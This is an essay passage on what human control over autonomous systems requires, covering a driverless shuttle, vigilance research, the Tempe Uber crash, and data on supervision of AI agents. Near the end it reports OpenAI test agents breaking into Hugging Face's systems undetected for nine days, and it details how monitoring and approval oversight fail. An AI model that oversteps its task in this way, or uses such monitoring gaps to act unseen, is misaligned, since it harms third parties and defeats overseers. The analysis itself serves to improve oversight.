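Authorship can also be limited to the route by which an outcome comes about. Fischer borrows a case from Carolina Sartorio in which a runaway train is heading for a man tied to the track. Someone who wants the man dead believes that a gap in the main line would derail the train, so he flips a switch to send it along a side track, which rejoins the main line before reaching the man. In fact, somebody has already repaired the main line. The train kills the man, as it would have if it had stayed on the main line. The person at the switch determined only the train's route, and Sartorio judges that he is to blame for his wicked intention but not for the death.

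Fischer's own example of a failure to act supports the same conclusion. John sees a child drowning, thinks he could easily save her, and walks on because he can't be bothered. Unknown to him, sharks would have eaten him before he reached her. Fischer thinks John is not responsible for failing to save the child, though he would have been if there had been no sharks. The sharks matter because they remove his power over whether the child lives, even though they do nothing to him and play no part in his decision. The decision not to try was still his, and we can blame him for it.

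Jones is harder to fit into this pattern, because most people hold him responsible for something he could not have prevented. This is probably because he *does* something, and what he does comes from him. Fischer says that guidance control is valuable as a form of self-expression rather than for making a difference to what happens, since people who have it are writing part of the story of their lives. In his 1982 article, where "control" meant the freedom to do otherwise, Fischer wrote that "you can be in charge without being in control". He contrasted Jones with a man who is a puppet because a neurologist produces his decisions one by one, though neither man can do otherwise.

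Someone who merely stands ready to intervene is responsible for something different from the person who acts. If a learner drives into a cyclist while her instructor sees it coming and doesn't brake, only the learner has hit the cyclist. But the instructor had the power to prevent the collision and let it happen, so he may well be the more blameworthy of the two.

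## What a supervisor of an autonomous system must be able to do

A person supervising a machine often has less information than a driving instructor, who sits next to the learner and sees the same road. For example, a driverless shuttle might carry visitors between a railway station and a hospital at 18 kilometres an hour, on a road it shares with pedestrians. A supervisor in a control room watches through its cameras and can press a button to stop it. On most runs she never presses it. If she is in control of the shuttle on those runs, it is because she would stop it if it went wrong, and that depends on several conditions being met.

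### From noticing to stopping

The supervisor has to notice that something is wrong and understand what she sees. A shuttle that slows down near a crossing may be giving way to someone, or it may have lost its position. She then has to decide to intervene soon enough to make a difference. The stop button and its radio link have to work. The shuttle also has to stop when it receives the signal, which it may not do if its software gives the timetable priority over remote commands.

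A failure at any step prevents the stop. Suppose each of the six steps succeeds 95% of the time, provided the earlier ones have succeeded. The chance that a deviation leads to a successful stop is then 0.95^6, or about 0.74. Although each step looks reliable on its own, the supervisor would fail to stop about one deviation in four.

The supervisor must also complete all the steps in the limited time available. At 18 kilometres an hour, the shuttle covers five metres every second. Suppose a child steps into the road 20 metres ahead and the shuttle doesn't detect her. The supervisor takes one and a half seconds to notice, one second to understand what is happening, half a second to decide and half a second to press the button. By then, the shuttle has travelled 17.5 metres. If it needs another five metres to brake, it stops two and a half metres past the point where the child stepped out, although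 the supervisor made no mistake.

The decision need not involve deliberation. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) counts it as a real decision when someone sees that a factory robot is milliseconds away from severely injuring a worker and slams the stop button by reflex. The paper also describes people who have time to think but may still fail to intervene. Someone who has to file a report after overriding a system may let a bad output stand because she doubts that she could justify the override. A manager who checks a hiring system for unfairness may also have the job of inviting only the best candidates, and the two duties can conflict. The shuttle's supervisor would have a similar conflict if her employer judged her by how many runs arrived on time.

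Sterz and colleagues call a broken stop button a pseudo-option, because it only seems to give the person influence. They distinguish pseudo-options from options that are real but unattractive, such as stopping a whole production line for fun.

### Masks and finks

A supervisor can easily discover a broken button by pressing it. Other failures are harder to find because the supervisor does have the ability in ordinary conditions. Philosophers have described two ways something can have a disposition and still not behave as that disposition would lead us to expect.

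In 1994, C. B. Martin described a device he called an electro-fink. *Antidotes all the way down?* (Bird 2004) explains how it works. A wire is live if it is disposed to conduct a current when a conductor touches it. The electro-fink detects contact and immediately cuts the wire's connection to the generator, so the wire is live only until something touches it. This is possible because a trigger usually takes time to have its effect, and the disposition can disappear in the meantime.

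Bird's own examples, which he calls antidotes and others call masks, leave the disposition in place. A man who has taken an antidote can swallow a poison and survive, although the poison is unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that packing material can stop a fragile glass from breaking without altering the glass. A mask changes the conditions that the disposition needs to have its usual effect, whereas a fink removes the disposition.

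Suppose the shuttle's supervisor is reading messages on her phone. She still has the ability to stop the shuttle, because her training and eyesight are as good as before and the button still works. But her distraction masks that ability, since the shuttle could leave the road without her noticing.

Now suppose she is watching closely, but one computer on the shuttle handles both navigation and stop commands. In ordinary conditions it has enough capacity for both, so the button works in every test. But when the navigation software fails, it uses up all the computer's capacity, and the stop command has no effect. This is a fink, because the fault that makes the shuttle go wrong also removes the supervisor's power to stop it.

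The two problems call for different checks. Bird points out that someone can take an antidote long before the poison, while a fink has to act after the trigger and before the usual effect. A manager who walks into the control room can see that the supervisor is on her phone. But engineers won't discover the overloaded computer by pressing the button while the shuttle is running normally. To find that fault by testing, they would have to make the navigation fail, preferably on an empty track, and then press it.

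Bird admits that it can be hard to tell a fink from an antidote. When a bad-tempered man feels himself getting angry, he might take a fast-acting drug that removes his irritability for a while, or he might keep quiet and remain just as irritable. Panic in a supervisor can also work either way. She may forget what the button is for, or know exactly what to do but fumble.

### General and specific abilities

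The supervisor on her phone is still able to stop the shuttle in one sense but not in another. Philosophers distinguish a general ability, which people keep even when circumstances prevent them from using it, from a specific ability, which they have only when they can use it here and now. A violinist whose only violin is being repaired has the general ability to play but can't play tonight. The distracted supervisor likewise has a general ability to stop shuttles, but she lacks the specific ability to stop this one if it swerves in the next few seconds. She could look up from her phone whenever she liked, but the swerve wouldn't prompt her to, so she would look up in time only by luck.

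According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen similarly hold that a glass in packing material is not disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck without the packing. In the same way, the distracted supervisor would be disposed to stop a failing shuttle when she is watching, but not to stop one now. An opponent can reply that an exact duplicate of the glass without the packing would clearly be fragile, and that a thing's dispositions depend only on what it is like in itself.

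Even if this reply works for glasses, it doesn't work for control over a particular object. An exact duplicate of the supervisor, sitting at a console not connected to a shuttle, controls nothing. Whether the shuttle is under control depends on the console, the radio link and the phone as well as the supervisor.

Adding an exception for every obstacle would be a mistake, though. Bird objects to replacing a poison's disposition to kill with a disposition to kill in the absence of any antidote, because nobody could list all the antidotes. A manufacturer who promised that the button would work "unless something interferes" would have the same problem, and the supervisor could not learn from the promise when to trust the button.

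Finks can also help a supervisor. In *Finkish Dispositions*, Lewis describes a thing that gains a disposition when its trigger occurs. Suppose a console stays locked during normal running, to prevent accidental stops, and unlocks as soon as the shuttle reports a fault. While it is locked, the supervisor can't stop the shuttle, but she would be able to stop it after any reported fault. Passengers may be safer with this console than with the overloaded computer, even though only the computer lets her stop the shuttle on an ordinary day. They mainly need to know what she could do in an emergency.

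### A thousand runs

Suppose the shuttle makes 1,000 runs, and 20 of them go wrong and would end badly unless somebody intervened. The supervisor notices 12 of these, tries to stop all 12, and stops nine in time. She never stops a run that is going well.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Deviations that she notices | 12 ÷ 20 | 60% |
| Attempts that succeed | 9 ÷ 12 | 75% |
| Deviations that she corrects | 9 ÷ 20 | 45% |
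| Runs that would end well without her | 980 ÷ 1,000 | 98.0% |
| Runs that end well with her | 989 ÷ 1,000 | 98.9% |

The 45% is the best measure of her control because it is how often she would correct the shuttle if it went wrong. It is the product of the 60% and the 75%. The 75% corresponds to Shepherd's success rate, so it leaves out the eight deviations she never noticed. It would be the same if she had noticed only four and stopped three.

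The 98.9% mostly measures the shuttle's performance. With nobody in the control room, 98.0% of the runs would still have ended well, so even a perfect supervisor could have added only two percentage points. Suppose that on an easier route only five runs in 1,000 go wrong, and the supervisor sleeps through all of them. Her route has a record of 99.5%, higher than 98.9%, although she has corrected nothing. On a harder route, where 200 runs in 1,000 would go wrong without correction, a supervisor who corrects 45% of the deviations will have a record of only 89%.

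Short records are even less informative. If each run has an independent 2% chance of going wrong, an unsupervised shuttle will complete 20 runs in a row without trouble about two times in three. An operator who cited such a record as evidence of good supervision would be crediting the supervisor with the shuttle's reliability.

It is hard to estimate how often a supervisor corrects a shuttle's deviations when the shuttle rarely deviates. If the supervisor corrects nine of 20 deviations, or 45%, a standard 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about 26% to 66%. At 20 deviations per 1,000 runs, the operator would need about 5,000 runs to observe 100 deviations. Staging some failures would be quicker, but a supervisor who suspected a test might watch more closely than usual.

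The operator can also use the separate figures to decide what to improve. The supervisor never notices eight of the 11 deviations she fails to correct. If the button caused all three of her failed attempts, a perfect button would raise her correction rate from 45% to 60%. If she noticed every deviation and still stopped three-quarters of them, her correction rate would be 75%.

How much control she has is different from how much good she does. If she also stopped nine healthy runs and those passengers missed their appointments, she would still have corrected 45% of the deviations, but only 980 runs would end well, the same number as without her. She could prevent all 20 bad outcomes by stopping the shuttle at the start of every run, but nobody would get to the hospital. The 45% would also be much less reassuring if the nine deviations she corrected were shuttles creeping onto the grass and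 the 11 she missed included every shuttle heading for a pedestrian.

### Published conditions for control

Several accounts cover most of the steps from noticing to stopping, but they differ on what else belongs to control. Nyholm (2022), in *A new control problem?*, lists five aspects of a person's control over something: whether it fits the person's values, wishes or instructions; whether they understand it; whether they can monitor it; whether they can intervene, and how precisely and easily; and whether they can change or stop it. Control can also be more or less direct. A driver controls a car by turning the wheel, and a passenger by telling the chauffeur where to go.

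Sterz and colleagues take the main purpose of human oversight to be reducing risk. They say that for oversight to be effective, the person overseeing the system needs *causal power* (the means to make a relevant difference) and *epistemic access* (enough knowledge of the situation). The person also needs *self-control* (the ability to choose a course of action and carry it through) and *fitting intentions*, which for an overseer means wanting to reduce the risk.

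In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define being in control as being able to choose realistic goals that are "not a foregone conclusion" and reliably reach them. This requires a working loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention, enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way (*requisite variety*), and sufficient agreement between the goals of the different parts of a system.

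The table shows roughly where each account deals with the six steps.

| Step | Nyholm | Sterz and colleagues | Chin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Monitoring | Epistemic access, self-control | Sensing |
| Understand | Understanding | Epistemic access | Sensing, decision-making |
| Decide | Not listed separately | Self-control, fitting intentions | Decision-making |
| Act in time | Ease of intervention | Causal power, epistemic access | Intervention, requisite variety |
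| Have means that work | Intervening, changing, stopping | Causal power | Intervention |
| Have the system comply | Fit with instructions | Causal power | Goal alignment |

Nyholm notes that different people may have different aspects of control. If one person watches the cameras but only her manager may order a stop, the two of them together may have every aspect on Nyholm's list. Whether they can stop the shuttle in time depends on how quickly she can reach the manager. Requisite variety is useful for a different problem, which arises when one supervisor oversees ten shuttles. She may be able to deal with any one of them, but not with two that go wrong at once.

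#### Does a reliable machine give anyone control?

The shuttle's 980 good runs seem to count towards people's control over it on Nyholm's list, since the shuttle does what they want on those runs. Nyholm does not claim that this is enough for control by itself. The good runs can hardly give the supervisor much control, because they would have gone just as well without her.

Chin and colleagues exclude goals that people would reliably achieve by doing nothing. Humanity doesn't control the sunrise, for example, because the sun will rise whatever anyone does. Similarly, the supervisor's next run is almost certain to end well even if she does nothing, but a run that has already gone wrong won't be stopped unless somebody acts. This is another reason to judge her by the 20 bad runs instead of all 1,000. She stops only nine of the 20. Chin and colleagues say that how often a person must succeed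 to count as reliable depends on the context, but 45% is surely too low for a shuttle among pedestrians.

They also write that "being in control is an active state" in which someone or something must be acting. This seems to imply that the teacher reading at her desk is not in control. Yet their definition describes an ability, and they give a school teacher as an example of someone who can be in control. They could avoid the difficulty by choosing a broader goal, such as keeping order all year, which would require the teacher to act now and then.

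Their definition also does not require people to control their machines. A hospital that could quickly arrange taxis might be in control of getting its visitors there even if nobody could stop the shuttle. But a pedestrian in front of the shuttle needs somebody to have control over the shuttle itself.

#### Does a supervisor have to be willing?

A teacher who hears a fight and stays in his chair has the knowledge and the power to stop it, but not the willingness. Of the three accounts, only that of Sterz and colleagues makes willingness a separate condition. In their summary, an overseer is effective if and only if they are morally responsible and have fitting intentions, so the teacher is responsible for the fight but ineffective. Their four conditions together come close to dispositional control because they require willingness as well as power.

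Employers have some influence over a supervisor's willingness to oversee a system well. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and research on job design, accepts that designers may not be able to stop people with bad intentions from overseeing a system badly. It suggests that more motivating and satisfying work could make suitable intentions more likely.

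Sterz and colleagues say that if watching a fleet of autonomous vehicles is so dull that a normal person can't keep their mind from wandering, the person lacks self-control and their oversight becomes ineffective. By their own formula, that person is not morally responsible for the dangers they miss. It would be natural to blame whoever designed the job instead. A driver who lets her mind wander while coasting downhill is different if she could have kept her attention on the road.

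In a footnote, they say that by self-control they mean guidance control, but they define it as the ability to choose any course of action available in one's situation and follow it through. Jones has guidance control without that ability, since Black would prevent him from choosing differently. A supervisor needs the stronger ability they define. If she could only leave the shuttle alone, she would protect nobody, even if she had excellent reasons for doing so.

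#### Oversight and control

Sterz and colleagues count stopping a machine while it is running as part of oversight. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, would call that control. They use "control" for operational measures people take before or during a system's use to prevent failures, and "oversight" for reviewing past events or for management and policy work. In their terms, the supervisor exercises control when she stops the shuttle, and a committee that reads her log the next morning exercises oversight.

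Manheim and Homewood count automatic anomaly detection as oversight, but the person it alerts still needs a way to intervene, such as a stop button. They conclude that oversight can prevent failures only with the help of control.

They divide control by timing and organizational level, which does not settle whether an unused power counts as control. They describe control as actions but also draw on a definition from research on company boards, in which control is a capacity to initiate, limit or end action. By that definition, the supervisor has control even during a run in which she never touches the button.

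They also warn that a person can be in the loop without having much influence. Some organizations employ people to approve decisions that a computer has already made, without building the system to act on those people's judgment. Such a person acts on every decision, but may have less control than a supervisor on the loop who rarely acts and whose stop button works.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

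European Union law requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14*, as worded on 27 July 2026, requires developers to design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use, in order to prevent or minimize risks to health, safety or fundamental rights.

Article 14 entered into force with the rest of the Act on 1 August 2024, but it does not apply yet. Under an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, it will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of a use listed in Annex III, such as remote biometric identification. It will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products that Annex I covers. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates.

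For systems already on the market when the rules start to apply, the duties generally begin only if their designs later change significantly. But providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

The article's main list concerns what people can do. Providers must supply a system in such a way that its overseers "are enabled, as appropriate and proportionate" to do five things:

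1. Understand the system's capacities and limits and monitor its operation.
2. Remain aware that people tend to rely too much on automated output.
3. Interpret the output correctly.
4. Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
5. Intervene in its operation, or halt it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

A system can meet every requirement on this list even if no overseer ever intervenes, so the law requires the means of dispositional control. This is reasonable, because requiring interventions would make people interfere with systems that were working well.

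A supervisor can have the means to control a system without being ready to use them. The list covers noticing, understanding, deciding and stopping, but it sets no time limit or success rate, and it cannot make a supervisor willing to act. Knowing about a tendency to rely too much on a machine does not remove the tendency. Providers who attended only to the stop button would not help the shuttle's supervisor notice the eight deviations she missed.

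Sterz and colleagues read the word "effectively" in the article's first paragraph as setting a minimum level of effectiveness for oversight measures. On that reading, a stop button would not be enough if the people responsible for it had no realistic chance of noticing when to press it. But the article does not specify how to measure that level.

For remote biometric identification, the article requires people to exercise control over each decision, not merely to be able to act. Nobody deploying such a system may act or make a decision based on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

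## How human supervisors perform when they are needed

A law that requires a stop button doesn't ensure that the person beside it will notice when to press it. Psychologists have studied how well people notice such moments since the Second World War, when British aircrew patrolling the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for the small blips that meant a German submarine. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a research survey written with tank crews in mind, recounts that these observers were highly trained and clearly motivated, yet missed more and more submarines the longer they watched.

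### Watching for something rare

The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. He built a simulated radar display, the Clock Test, on which a pointer moved in single steps and occasionally made a double one. People had to watch for two hours and report the double steps. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then declined more slowly. Later experimenters found the same pattern in many other tasks, and psychologists call it the vigilance decrement. The decline is usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it happens in the first 15.

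*The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this work, compares results from three laboratories in which signals came about 30 times an hour. In one, people detected about 85% of the signals at first and about 75% at the end. In the other two, detection fell from around 70% to a little above 50%. So people who watch for a long time remain useful, but they may miss nearly half of the signals.

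Mackworth also found that a half-hour break, a telephone call in the middle of the watch, or telling people how well they were doing could reduce or even remove the decline. Urging them to pay special attention had no effect. In 1958, Jenkins found that a 30-second pause every five minutes greatly reduced the decline. An employer who wants alert supervisors should therefore change their working hours and tell them what they missed.

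These experiments may give too favourable a picture of real supervisors. People detect a smaller share of signals when signals are rarer, and a shuttle that goes wrong on 2% of its runs gives its supervisor far fewer than 30 an hour. But laboratory signals are often faint and brief, and people detect stronger and longer ones more reliably, so a supervisor might easily notice a shuttle driving onto the grass. The participants only had to report what they saw, so their scores cover only the first of the steps from noticing to stopping and don't show how many would have stopped a machine in time.

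### Unable, unwilling or looking elsewhere

Someone who misses more signals late in a watch may have lost some of her ability to distinguish them from the background. Alternatively, she may see them as well as before but be less ready to report them, because she wants stronger evidence first. Or she may have stopped looking, which masks an ability she still has.

Signal detection theory helps to separate the first two by counting false alarms as well as hits. Its measure of sensitivity is

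d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve. Suppose a supervisor at first flags 80% of faulty runs and 10% of healthy ones. Her d′ is about 2.1. An hour later, she flags only 60% of faulty runs. If her false alarms have fallen to 3%, her d′ is still about 2.1, so she has only become more cautious. If they are still at 10%, her d′ has dropped to about 1.5, and she really is worse at telling the two kinds of run apart.

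Almost as soon as researchers began to use the theory, they disagreed about which of these happens. In 1963, Jane Mackworth and Taylor asked people to watch for brief pauses in the movement of a clock hand, and found that d′ fell during the watch. Two years later, Broadbent and Gregory showed people a flash of light every three and a half seconds, asked them to report the slightly brighter ones, and found no fall. Baddeley and Colquhoun (1969) showed a row of six disks every two seconds, with one disk slightly too large in between 2% and 36% of the displays. Hits and false alarms both tended to decrease over time, but d′ did not change.

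*Vigilance and Target Detection* concludes that the decline often comes from greater caution about reporting signals, perhaps because people learn how rare the signals are. Losses of sensitivity seem to occur mainly in very demanding tasks, such as when events come quickly and the signals are hard to make out. This caution can be reasonable. If 20 runs in 1,000 are faulty, a supervisor who flags 80% of faulty runs and 10% of healthy ones will make 16 useful stops and 98 needless ones. A supervisor who flags 60% and 3% will make 12 useful stops and about 29 needless ones. An employer might prefer the second supervisor because she makes fewer needless stops, but a pedestrian would prefer the first because she catches more faulty runs.

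Much of the evidence is too limited to settle the matter. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) point out in *Beyond detection rate* that a falling detection rate could reflect either change, and that in many common tasks people make too few false alarms for researchers to calculate the two measures reliably. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* finds that researchers still rely too heavily on hit rates and reaction times. Periods when people aren't looking add to the difficulty, because they reduce both hits and false alarms and so can look like caution.

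Training can help with caution. In several studies, people who had practised with frequent signals did better in a later test than those who had practised with rare ones, regardless of how often signals appeared in the test. An operator who stages failures to measure a supervisor's performance may therefore also improve it.

### Six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel. Her job was to watch the road with her hands above the wheel and her foot above the brake, and to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs what happened.

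| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Speeds up to about 44 mph (71 km/h) | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | First detects the pedestrian, but classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 3.9 | Leaves a bend, 243 feet from the point of impact | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognizes an emergency and holds off braking for one second | Still looking down |
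| 1 | Still holding off braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control as she steers | Starts to steer left |

The car's software never classified the woman as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. They had also set it to delay emergency braking for one second, so that it could check for a false alarm or the operator could take over. It did not alert the operator when that second began.

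An attentive operator could have seen the pedestrian during a normal scan of the road once the car left the bend. She could have stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of that point. The actual operator had about one second to notice the pedestrian and respond, while the NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four.

Investigators based this estimate on sight lines and on braking tests of the car. Four days after the crash, a police officer drove the car slowly towards the site while a colleague stood with a bicycle where the pedestrian had been. The officer could see the colleague from 637 feet away. The test shows that the pedestrian was visible, but the officer presumably knew what to look for, so the test doesn't show how quickly an operator who expected an empty road would have noticed her. The NTSB says only that an attentive operator would "likely"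 have had enough time.

Phone records show that the operator's account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. On her first lap of the route, she had looked down continuously for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. At the 45 mph speed limit, a car travels about a third of a mile in that time.

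She was still able to take control. About 19 minutes before the crash, the car had alerted her that its automated system was switching off, and three seconds later she took over. An alert could apparently get her attention when she wasn't watching the road, but the car sounded one for the pedestrian only when it was too late to help.

### Relying on a machine that rarely fails

The NTSB describes the operator's distraction as a typical effect of *automation complacency*, which means watching an automated system too little, usually because it seldom fails. Researchers have found complacency in simulated industrial plants and in air traffic control, and investigators have found it in aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship. The less often a system fails, the worse people are at detecting its failures. The Tempe operator had completed her route 73 times with the car driving itself,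 and Uber's test cars had covered it about 50,000 times.

If a better machine makes its supervisor less watchful, her control over it can fall while its passengers become safer. The shuttle supervisor described earlier corrected nine of 20 deviations, so 11 runs ended badly. Suppose engineers halve the deviations to ten, and the supervisor grows so used to good runs that she corrects only two. Eight runs now end badly instead of 11, although her correction rate has dropped from 45% to 20%.

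It is hard to know how much complacency contributed in Tempe. The NTSB also calls the operator's behaviour deliberate, and streaming a show at work breaks the rules whether or not the machine is reliable. But other operators also broke the rules. In the 11 months to February 2018, Uber caught 18 violating its phone policy, retrained nine and dismissed nine. Managers seldom checked the in-car video, usually only after someone reported a problem, so the true number may have been much higher.

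About five months before the crash, Uber had also stopped putting a second operator in each car. If two people each independently notice 60% of hazards, together they will notice 84%. In practice, each may rely on the other to notice hazards, but a colleague in the next seat would also have discouraged the operator from watching television. After the crash, Uber brought back the second operator and installed cameras that alert an operator who looks away from the road for several seconds.

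Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking, because its radar could interfere with the test system's. Volvo, which built the car, simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements. Its braking system avoided a collision in 17 without any help from a driver, and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real system might have done worse. Still, Uber had disabled a safeguard that didn't depend on anyone's attention and relied instead on a driver who got bored.

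An accident report is a poor source for estimating how often supervisors succeed. The NTSB lists 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's self-driving test cars. In one, an operator took over to avoid an oncoming vehicle that had entered the test car's lane, then hit a parked car. Without the parked car, the takeover would have succeeded and would not be on the list.

### How long it takes to take over

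Many researchers have timed drivers as they take back control of an automated car, mostly in simulators. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019), by Bo Zhang and colleagues, combines 129 such studies. Drivers took a little under three seconds on average, though the results varied a good deal between studies. They took longer if they were holding a device such as a phone or doing something that required their eyes. They were quicker when the situation was urgent, when the car used a sound or vibration instead of only a visual signal, and when they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment.

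The Tempe operator's three seconds, with an alert, were therefore about normal. But an attentive operator who braked three seconds after the car left the bend would have been too late to stop. The comparison is rough, since someone already watching the road should react sooner than someone who first has to look up and work out what is going on.

Takeover studies provide little evidence about how supervisors perform without a warning. They usually measure response time from the car's takeover request, so drivers don't have to notice the problem unaided. The measurement often ends when the driver first steers or brakes, however badly. A driver who grabs the wheel within two seconds and swerves into the next lane can therefore count as having taken over quickly, despite hardly having regained control. Drivers do benefit from having done earlier takeovers, which suggests that practice helps,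 at least on the same day.

### Skills that nobody uses

A person's ability to take over from a machine is less durable, as a disposition, than a wine glass's fragility, as the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), writing mainly about industrial plant operators. Designers automate a plant because they think people are unreliable, but they leave operators the tasks that the designers can't work out how to automate, including dealing with emergencies.

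People lose physical skills when they don't use them. An experienced operator brings a process to the right level with a few well-judged adjustments, while an inexperienced one overcorrects and makes it swing back and forth. Bainbridge argued that an expert who has spent years only monitoring may have become inexperienced again. Knowledge fades too, because people recall what they use often and learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens.

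Someone who runs a plant by hand knows what it has been doing for the last hour. An operator who suddenly has to take over, usually because something has gone wrong, must first find out what the plant has been doing. She therefore needs more skill than an ordinary shift requires, but she is likely to have less than someone who runs the plant by hand.

The problem could go unnoticed in early automation because the first people to monitor automated plants had previously run them by hand. Their successors would lack that experience. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training people to do so.

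Bainbridge's argument predicts that Shepherd's success rate, which counts only the occasions when a person tries, will fall as a machine improves. Complacency separately lowers the chance that the person will try at all. Only this second effect is visible in the Tempe crash, where the operator had taken over promptly 19 minutes earlier. Bainbridge gave reasons to expect skills to fade but did not measure how fast they do, and the rate surely depends on the skill. Landing an aircraft or correcting a large computer program takes far more skill than pressing a stop button, which takes almost none.

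### People supervising AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that can use tools, for example to run code or send messages. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people supervised such agents in late 2025 and early 2026. Anthropic makes Claude Code, an agent that writes and edits software. By default, the user has to approve each action, so she is in the loop. She can instead let Claude Code approve its own actions and interrupt when she wants to, which puts her on the loop.

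Users relied more on full automatic approval as they gained experience with Claude. People with fewer than 50 sessions used it in about 20% of them, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is the period from when Claude starts work until it stops. Anthropic takes the higher interruption rate as a sign that experienced users are still monitoring, and says that good oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters".

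That is close to dispositional control, but an interruption rate doesn't measure it. We would need to know how many turns went wrong and how many of those the user stopped. If 10% of turns went wrong, a 9% interruption rate could mean that users stopped nine in ten of them, which would make them excellent supervisors. If 30% went wrong, the same rate would mean that they stopped at most three in ten.

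Many interruptions also have little to do with preventing mistakes. In a sample of 500,000, people most often stepped in to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), or because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Others did so because they had all the help they needed (7%), wanted to do the next step themselves (7%), or had changed what they wanted (5%). Claude sorted the interruptions into these groups, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from checking the conversations by hand.

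Anthropic's own staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This suggests that staff intervened less because there was less to correct, though they may also have been watching less closely. The typical turn lasted only about 45 seconds, too short for attention to fade much. But by January 2026 the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes, well beyond the point at which people watching a radar screen begin to miss things, and Anthropic's figures don't show whether anyone was watching.

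#### Approving each action

Keeping a person in the loop does not guarantee that she examines what she approves. *The human in the loop illusion*, published in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, reports that people approve 93% of agents' requests for permission. The software developer Willison wrote on his blog in August 2026 that "confirmation fatigue is real" and that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make them behave safely.

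His worry is plausible, but the 93% approval rate doesn't establish it. If 93% of requests are harmless, a careful reviewer will approve 93% of them, and a careless one clicking at random could approve the same number. To tell them apart, someone would have to mix known bad requests in with the others and count how many each reviewer refused.

Anthropic also sampled almost a million individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. A person appeared to be in the loop for 73% of them. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex, perhaps because approving every step of a long task is impractical. Only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible. This matters for control because a supervisor who can undo a mistake later doesn't have to notice it immediately. But Anthropic could see each action only in isolation, and a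 series of reversible actions might together have an effect that nobody can undo.

Claude can also stop and ask. On the most complex tasks it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. These questions can help supervisors as the alert that made the Tempe operator take over did. They also have the same weakness, since an agent that doesn't recognize its mistake has no reason to ask about it. Anthropic warns that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

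#### Several agents at once

A person who lets one agent work by itself can start others. Anthropic counted sessions and turns, so its data don't show how many agents each person was overseeing at once. The closest evidence, from older laboratory studies of people watching several displays, is mixed. Jerison (1963) asked people to monitor three displays and found that their performance declined from the first signal. Adams and his colleagues had people watch between 6 and 36 sources for several hours and found little or no decline, although people still missed many signals.

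One possible explanation is that a demanding task keeps people interested until it overwhelms them. Loeb and colleagues found that increasing a task's demands helped only up to a rather low level, after which people did worse. *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* likewise describes how a task's demands affect when the decline begins and how large it is. None of these displays resembled an agent, whose work a supervisor has to understand as well as see. A supervisor might notice at once that ten agents had finished and still need an hour to find out which had made a mistake.

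### Nine days in July

A supervisor with plenty of time can fail in the same way as one with two seconds. In a technical report of August 2026, OpenAI says that between 11 and 13 July, AI agents it was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's own data.

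An alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to investigate one of their test runs, which at first showed no sign of a connection with the attack. On 20 July, they found evidence of the connection and stopped the tests, nine days after the break-in began and a week after it ended. They hadn't known that they needed to stop the tests sooner, but nothing in these dates suggests that they lacked the power to do so.

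We can't infer from one incident how often such monitoring fails, since a company is less likely to publish a long report about a problem that its staff caught within the hour. But the case clearly shows the difference between being able to intervene and being ready to. OpenAI had its agents under control throughout the attack if the ability to intervene is enough for control. It did not if control also requires that trouble would prompt the person to act, just as the teacher absorbed in his novel doesn't control a fight he can't hear.

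Better alarms would not have fully solved the problem, because staff can notice a warning and still misjudge how serious it is. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, a monitoring tool alerted staff to unusual activity, and they traced it to agents taking the same kind of test. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

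## Control fixed in advance, without the power to intervene

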